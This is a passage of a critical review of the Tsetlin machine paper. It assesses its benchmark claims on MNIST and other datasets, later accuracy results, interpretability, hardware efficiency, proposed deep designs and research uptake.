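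The noisy XOR dataset is also the main evidence for Granmo's claim, in the abstract of version 1, that the machine's advantage in accuracy "increases with lack of data". He varied the size of the dataset from 1,000 to 20,000 examples, and the gap between the machine and the network widened as the data shrank. In an intermediate revision he adds that the machine performs robustly with small training sets in all of his experiments. But the other benchmarks each have a single training size, so they can't show how accuracy changes with the amount of data.

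He also says that the machine beats naive Bayes when data are scarce, which would be notable because naive Bayes has few parameters and usually does well with small samples. The XOR curve can't support this, since naive Bayes does no better than chance at any training set size. Iris offers a little support, as the Tsetlin machine leads naive Bayes by 3.4 points with 120 training flowers. A fair summary is that the machine needed less data than one neural network on one artificial problem.

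### MNIST

MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of 28 by 28 pixels. Granmo turned each pixel into one bit, set to 1 if its brightness was above 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. He took most of the rival results from a public list of MNIST scores and trained the three marked "binarized" himself, on the same bits as the Tsetlin machine.

| Method | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Two-layer network, 800 hidden units | 98.6 |
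| Tsetlin machine | 98.2 |
| K-nearest neighbours | 97.2 |
| Three-layer network, 500 + 150 hidden units | 97.1 |
| 40 principal components + quadratic classifier | 96.7 |
| 1,000 radial basis functions + linear classifier | 96.4 |
| Logistic regression (binarized) | 91.5 |
| Linear classifier | 88.0 |
| Decision tree (binarized) | 87.8 |
| Multinomial naive Bayes (binarized) | 83.2 |

The machine makes about 180 errors on the test set and the best network about 140. Granmo points out that the machine is at a disadvantage because its input is only black and white. But it is also much larger. With 40,000 clauses and 1,568 literals, it has 62.7 million automata, whereas a network with 800 hidden units has about 636,000 weights. After training, each automaton's choice can be stored in one bit, but the machine still needs roughly three times as much memory as the network does at 32 bits per weight.

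The choice of comparison methods makes the Tsetlin machine look better. Granmo left out convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, and any method that distorts or enhances the training images, because he wanted to compare basic algorithms. He acknowledges that enhanced methods had reached 99.79%. Those exclusions are defensible in a first paper on a new algorithm, but his reason doesn't explain why he left out a support vector machine. *The Convolutional Tsetlin Machine* (Granmo, Glimsdal and colleagues, 2019) lists one at 98.57%, which would have placed it above the Tsetlin machine here, and a simple convolutional network at 99.06%.

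### Does the machine resist overfitting?

On the digits, Granmo argues that the rivals other than naive Bayes do very well on the training data and fail to carry this over to the test data. The Tsetlin machine does the same, though to a lesser degree: it scores 100.0% on the training digits and 95.7% on the test digits. Its drop from training to test accuracy is smaller than the network's on only one of three benchmarks:

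| Benchmark | Tsetlin machine, drop in points | Neural network, drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| Binary Iris | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Binary Digits | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| Axis & Allies | 8.5 | 5.0 |

A larger drop from training to test accuracy doesn't necessarily make a classifier worse, because test accuracy matters most in use, and the Tsetlin machine has the best or joint-best test accuracy on all three. But Granmo uses the drop to measure overfitting, and by that measure the machine has no general advantage.

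MNIST provides better evidence. Over 400 epochs, training accuracy climbs towards 99.9%, and test accuracy also keeps rising, with small fluctuations. Granmo contrasts this with neural networks, whose test accuracy eventually falls if training continues without regularisation. He plots no network for comparison, so the contrast relies on general experience, but the machine's curve shows that long training did not reduce its test accuracy.

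Later software has not always been as stable. In *torchtsetlin*, Thambawita, Halvorsen and Granmo (2026) compared six Tsetlin machine libraries and also measured accuracy at the final epoch. One library reached 97.5% on MNIST by epoch 6, then fell to 10.49%, about the level of guessing. Another peaked near 88% on film reviews, but its accuracy swung from epoch to epoch and ended at 81.27% on average. Other libraries stayed stable on the same data, so the problem seems to lie in how particular libraries implement the method. Still, users can't assume that accuracy will be good at the final epoch.

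### From "outperforms" to "competitive"

In the abstract of version 1, Granmo claims that the machine outperforms neural networks, support vector machines, random forests, naive Bayes and logistic regression in four benchmarks. The list of contributions in that version describes the networks as "single layer neural networks", a weaker baseline than the abstract suggests. Later versions label them multilayer perceptrons but report the same Iris scores. Version 1 includes no results for random forests, which combine many decision trees, on Iris or the digits, so the claim to beat them in all four benchmarks had no basis for those two.

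With MNIST added, the machine no longer came first on every benchmark, and the claim became "competitive" accuracy on five benchmarks. That word fits the evidence. The machine won by modest margins against lightly tuned rivals on Iris and the digits, won clearly on noisy XOR, tied on the board game and came second to a plain network on MNIST. The claim that it needs much less data than neural networks lasted longer, and still appears as a conclusion in a revision that already describes the accuracy as "competitive".

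### Accuracy since 2018

The original Tsetlin machine had a weakness on images because each clause had to match the whole picture. A clause that recognised a curved stroke in one place could fail to match if the stroke moved by two pixels. Granmo and colleagues addressed this with the Convolutional Tsetlin Machine, in which each clause describes a small patch. On MNIST the patch is 10 by 10 pixels, which fits into a 28-by-28 image in 361 positions. The clause outputs 1 if it matches in at least one of them. Each patch also includes its coordinates as extra bits, so a clause can learn to match only in the upper left, for example. During training, the machine picks one of the matching patches at random and applies the usual Type I or Type II feedback to it.

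Accuracy on MNIST rose with the number of clauses, from 98.82% with 250 per class to 99.33% with 8,000. The same paper includes Fashion-MNIST, a harder dataset of clothing images in the same format. These are its mean results beside some of the rival scores it cites:

| Method | MNIST (%) | Fashion-MNIST (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tsetlin machine | 98.57 | 90.09 |
| Support vector machine | 98.57 | 89.7 |
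| Simple convolutional network | 99.06 | 90.7 |
| Convolutional Tsetlin Machine | 99.33 | 91.18 |
| PreActResNet-18 (a deep network) | 99.56 | 92.00 |

The abstract's higher figures, 99.4% and 91.5%, are the peaks of a single run, picked by looking at the test scores, a practice Granmo had avoided in 2018. The means over the last 100 of 250 epochs are more reliable and support the same conclusion, that the convolutional machine beat simple convolutional networks and lost to deeper ones. The plain machine's 98.57% is higher than the 98.2% in the original paper, perhaps partly because the images were converted to bits more carefully.

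Seven years later, results had hardly changed. Thambawita and colleagues ran the libraries on ten benchmarks, using previously published settings without further tuning. Excluding the library that collapsed, plain machines scored between 97.5% and 98.2% on MNIST, and convolutional ones between 98.9% and 99.1%. The best mean on Fashion-MNIST was 90.06%. All but one library solved noisy XOR perfectly in every run, an improvement on 2018, when Granmo's 100 runs ranged from 91.6% to 100%.

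The settings were fixed for reproducibility rather than high scores, so these results aren't the limit of what a Tsetlin machine can do. However, the same paper also reports results for convolutional machines with up to 64,000 clauses per class, eight times the 2019 maximum. With small batches, none exceeded 99.29% on MNIST, so adding clauses alone no longer seems to help.

The comparison is useful for choosing a library, but it shows little about how Tsetlin machines compare with other methods. It includes no neural networks, Granmo is one of its three authors, and all ten benchmarks come from earlier Tsetlin machine software or papers. They do not include CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs that Granmo and colleagues named in 2019 as a next step. On MNIST, the best of the 2026 results is below the 99.56% accuracy that a deep network had reached by 2018.

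## How researchers used and judged the paper

In the abstract of version 15, Granmo gives accuracy, interpretability and computational simplicity as reasons to use the Tsetlin machine. Much of the later work builds on its interpretability or its simplicity.

### Publication and uptake

The paper seems never to have appeared in a journal or at a conference. Researchers still cite it as a 2018 preprint, and *Unlocking Optimal Pattern Recognition with the Tsetlin Machine*, a summary by Literal Labs, which sells software built on the method, lists no other place of publication. Peer review might have caught some of the paper's mistakes, such as the mislabelled digits dataset.

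The paper had 99 citations in June 2026 according to OpenTrain, a website that indexes AI papers but doesn't name the database behind its count. Databases differ widely in how they count citations of preprints, so this is a rough figure. The paper's code repository, CAIR's *TsetlinMachine*, had 487 stars and 55 forks in August 2025. (CAIR is the Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research, Granmo's centre at Agder.)

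Later papers did appear at leading conferences. ML Anthology's page *Granmo, Ole-Christoffer* lists nine publications, including papers at AAAI and IJCAI, two large AI conferences. Zhang, Jiao and Granmo (2026) published the convergence proofs at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in *Convergence Analysis of Tsetlin Machines under Noise-Free and Noisy Training Conditions*.

At NeurIPS 2022, another major machine-learning conference, Seraj, Sharma and Granmo applied the machine to contextual bandits. In these problems, which extend the two-armed bandit problem, the learner sees some information before each choice, such as facts about a website visitor, and afterwards learns only the reward of the action it took. On eight of nine datasets, the Tsetlin machine did better than the other learners they tested. In an intermediate revision of the original paper, Granmo had suggested replacing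 the automata with another bandit algorithm, such as Thompson sampling, which picks each action with the probability that it is the best one. The 2022 team kept the automata and used Thompson sampling to choose between the learner's actions.

Other researchers have found uses for the vote v. *Uncertainty Quantification in the Tsetlin Machine* (2025) uses it to measure how certain a prediction is. *Target-confidence Recourse Using tSeTlin machines* (2026) uses a probabilistic version of the machine for recourse, which means telling people what they could change to get a different decision.

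It is unclear how many of the 99 citations come from Granmo's own centre and co-authors, but much of the work that develops the method comes from two groups, Granmo's at Agder and a hardware group at Newcastle University. Granmo is an author of all the conference papers above, so they show that reviewers accepted the method but are weaker evidence of how far it has spread.

### Can people read the rules?

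The first evidence for interpretability is that people can read single clauses. In the clause for handwritten 1s, the pixels that must be on lie near the middle of the grid and pixels that must be off lie on either side, so a reader can recognise a vertical stroke. The noisy XOR experiment gives an even clearer example. Granmo prints four of the learned clauses, and they match the four in the XOR table above, without any of the ten irrelevant inputs, so someone who knew nothing about the data could work out the rule.

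Clauses are also easy to read when the inputs are words, because a word has a meaning that a single pixel lacks. In medical notes, for example, a clause can combine "rash", "reaction" and "penicillin" into a rule for allergy, and a doctor can judge whether the rule makes sense.

The MNIST model is harder to interpret because it has 40,000 clauses. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need about 111 hours to look at them all, and would still not know how they combine. With a voting target of 50, a vote that reaches the target needs at least 50 matching clauses, and more if any negative clauses match too, so no single clause explains such a prediction. *A Methodology for Transparent Logic-Based Classification Using a Multi-Task Convolutional Tsetlin Machine* (2025) states that individual clauses cannot explain a prediction unless their interactions are taken into account.

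Granmo became more careful in his claims about interpretability. In the abstract of an intermediate revision, he wrote of "easy-to-interpret propositional formulas". In version 15, he wrote only that the formulas "facilitate interpretation", which is easier to defend.

Blakely and Granmo (2020) noted that most work relied on inspecting clauses one by one, which does not necessarily scale. They proposed formulas that calculate the importance of each input directly from the clauses, either for the whole model or for one prediction. *A Comparative Study of Feature Selection in Tsetlin Machines* (2025) describes manual inspection as intractable with hundreds or thousands of clauses, and similarly ranks inputs by how often they appear in clauses or how much weight they carry.

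Rankings help identify which inputs matter, but they discard the logic that was supposed to set the method apart. In the four clauses for XOR, for example, each of the literals x₁, x₂, ¬x₁ and ¬x₂ appears once in a positive clause and once in a negative one. The same is true of the opposite function, which outputs 1 when the inputs are equal. A ranking would correctly put x₁ and x₂ above the ten irrelevant inputs, but it could not be used to distinguish the two functions.

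The 2025 paper on transparent classification keeps more of the structure. For a given image, it combines only the matching clauses into a picture of the pixels behind the prediction. In a convolutional machine, the position of the matching patch also shows where in the image each clause applied. This explains why the machine classified one image as it did, but gives no overview of how it would classify others.

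In 2023, Granmo and his colleagues also tried to shorten the clauses by capping the number of literals in each. They kept the same accuracy with up to 80 times fewer literals. On three text datasets, accuracy rose as clauses got shorter, then fell gradually as they approached a single literal. This is the most convincing of the replies because it simplifies the model instead of summarising it. But it doesn't reduce the number of clauses, so a model with 40,000 of them still has too many to read.

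The board game Hex is a good test of the Tsetlin machine because players can judge the rules it learns. Two players take turns placing pieces, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with an unbroken chain. Giri, Granmo and colleagues (2022) trained a Tsetlin machine to predict the winner from positions on a 6-by-6 board after 2 to 22 moves. It averaged 92.1% test accuracy, higher than the neural networks, decision trees and other methods they compared it with. Each learned rule, called a clause, states where pieces must or must not be, so the researchers could draw it on the board and compare it with actual positions.

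A drawn clause is easier to discuss with a Hex player than a table of network weights, but it may not help the player. Accuracy figures and well-chosen pictures can't show whether it does. A stronger test would be to show people the clauses and ask them to predict the machine's output for new positions.

Granmo makes a further case for transparency in *Classification* (2022), the second chapter of his textbook. He derives simple formulas that exactly describe the outcome of learning for a machine that learns a single literal. The formulas are useful to anyone who wants to understand why a model learned what it did, but they cover only that very small case.

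### Speed, memory and chips

The efficiency claim depends on packing many yes/no values into one computer word. An MNIST clause has 1,568 possible literals, which fit into 49 words of 32 bits each, so a processor can check 32 literals at once. According to CAIR's *A Fast Tsetlin Machine Implementation Employing Bit-Wise Operators*, the code that accompanies the paper, this version needs about a tenth of the memory on MNIST, classifies 8 times faster and learns 3.5 times faster. Learning probably speeds up less because the machine still has to draw random feedback for the automata.

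These figures compare two programs for the same method, so they don't show that a Tsetlin machine is faster than other methods. A rough count suggests that the MNIST model is not especially light on computation. Checking 40,000 clauses of 49 words each takes about 2 million word operations per image, while the network with 800 hidden units needs about 636,000 multiplications. However, a logical operation takes less computation than a multiplication, and a program can stop checking a clause as soon as it finds one false literal. Zeng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Compact Tsetlin Machine Inference on CPUs Using Instruction-Level Optimization*, added such an early exit to a bitwise program for ordinary processors.

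Training also suits parallel hardware, because the clauses affect each other only through the vote. *Massively Parallel and Asynchronous Tsetlin Machine Architecture Supporting Almost Constant-Time Scaling* (2021) lets each clause learn without waiting for the others, so a clause usually learns from an outdated vote. This caused no significant loss of accuracy and made learning up to 50 times faster. On one graphics processor, learning time hardly changed from 20 to 7,000 clauses, then grew roughly in proportion to their number.

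At one bit per automaton, the trained MNIST model takes up 7.8 megabytes, while a typical microcontroller such as the STM32F746 has one megabyte of on-chip flash memory. Most clauses leave out most literals, so a program can save space by storing only the positions of the included literals. Each position among 1,568 literals takes 11 bits, so a clause with 35 literals would need 385 bits instead of 1,568.

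In *ETHEREAL*, Duan, Shafik and Yakovlev (2025) tested compressed machines on a board with this microcontroller, using eight real-world datasets. The compressed machines used less than a tenth of the time and energy per prediction that binarized neural networks did, which restrict their weights to two values. They also needed much less memory than random forests. This is better evidence than a count of operations because it comes from a real device and includes other methods. But the headline results don't compare the machines with random forests on speed or with binarized networks on memory, which someone choosing a method would also want to know.

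Researchers at Agder and Newcastle measured a purpose-built chip that classifies an image in 25.4 microseconds, including system overhead, and uses about 8.6 nanojoules per image. Its accuracy is 97.42% on MNIST and 84.54% on Fashion-MNIST, the same as software versions of the model it runs. On MNIST, it makes nearly four times as many errors as the larger convolutional machine from 2019. That may be a good trade-off in a battery-powered sensor, but the chip's energy figure applies to the smaller model it runs, not to the larger machine. *A Tsetlin Machine Image Classification Accelerator on a Flexible Substrate* (2025) extends the hardware work to circuits on bendable plastic film, which could be used in wearable health monitors, for example.

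Literal Labs sells the method. Its *Tsetlin Machines vs Neural Networks* (2025) presents it as a way to run explainable AI on microcontrollers with very little memory and power. The company's *An engine for deep learning* claims predictions "over 50× faster than neural networks" and energy savings of a similar size. Readers can't judge these figures without knowing which networks, tasks and devices the company compared. The *ETHEREAL* measurements support a more modest claim, a factor of more than ten against one kind of network on one board. The research and the business overlap, since Alex Yakovlev co-founded Literal Labs and co-authored both the *ETHEREAL* and the early-exit papers.

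### Deep and recurrent designs

In the same intermediate revision, Granmo proposed larger systems made of several Tsetlin machines. In the fully connected deep version, the clause outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. He wanted this because the board-game benchmark needed 10,000 clauses, which he attributed partly to the machine's flat, single-layer design and partly to its single value of s, which had to be as high as 40.

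His example of a second-layer formula, ¬(P ∧ ¬Q) ∧ (P ∧ ¬Q), contains a mistake. It requires the same clause to be both false and true, so it always outputs 0. The formula ¬(P ∧ ¬Q) ∧ ¬(¬P ∧ Q) works, and is true exactly when P and Q are equal.

Arranging clauses in layers can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose the label is 1 when an odd number of 12 inputs are 1. A flat list of clauses joined by OR needs 2,048 clauses, each with 12 literals. A layered machine could combine the inputs two at a time in 11 XOR steps of three clauses each, for a total of 33 clauses.

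Finding those 33 clauses is the hard part. Granmo suggested training each layer separately on the final labels. But in this example, the clause x₁ ∧ ¬x₂ matches as many label-0 rows as label-1 rows, so training the first layer on the labels doesn't favor keeping it, even though the next layer depends on it. Neural networks avoid this problem by sending error information back through all their layers. Granmo acknowledged that it was unclear how best to train his deeper designs.

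Researchers have since returned to Granmo's original proposal to stack machines. Yakovlev, Gorbenko and Shafik introduced and tested a multi-layer machine. Granmo and colleagues achieved depth in a different way in *The Tsetlin Machine Goes Deep*, which Thambawita and colleagues cite. The machine in that paper learns from graphs, in which links connect separate items. A clause at one item can use messages from clauses at neighbouring items, which produces nested rules.

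The recurrent design feeds the machine's output back as input at the next time step so that the machine can process sequences. To learn longer patterns, it would have to send rewards and penalties back to earlier steps, and Granmo left open how to do that. Nobody seems to have developed this design in its original form.

### Why neural networks remain more common

Much of the published criticism comes from the people who develop the method. Sharma, Granmo and Jiao (2022) wrote that the Tsetlin machine "has not been the go-to method for AI applications", mainly, they thought, because it differs in concept and theory from neural networks, which more people know and understand. To narrow the gap, they related the Tsetlin machine to the perceptron, an early neural network that adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. The connection shows in the voting step, where the clause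 outputs act as inputs with weights of +1 and −1.

Unfamiliarity probably explains part of why more engineers didn't adopt the Tsetlin machine, but it can't explain all of it, because engineers adopt unfamiliar methods when these solve problems they care about. Deep networks had better results on images, and they accept numbers directly, without conversion to bits.

In an intermediate revision of the paper, Granmo wrote that the Tsetlin machine inherently combats overfitting, but by 2023 he and his colleagues were writing that the plain machine overfits, much as neural networks do. To reduce this, they randomly left out clauses during training, a method that resembles dropout, a standard technique for neural networks.

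Neural networks have another advantage with text because they can learn from huge collections of writing before they see a particular task. A plain Tsetlin machine starts with no knowledge of what words mean, so it has to learn from labelled examples that "awful" and "dreadful" suggest the same label. *LLM-Guided Semantic Bootstrapping for Interpretable Text Classification with Tsetlin Machines* (2026) tries to make up for this by using a large language model, itself a neural network, to guide the machine's training.
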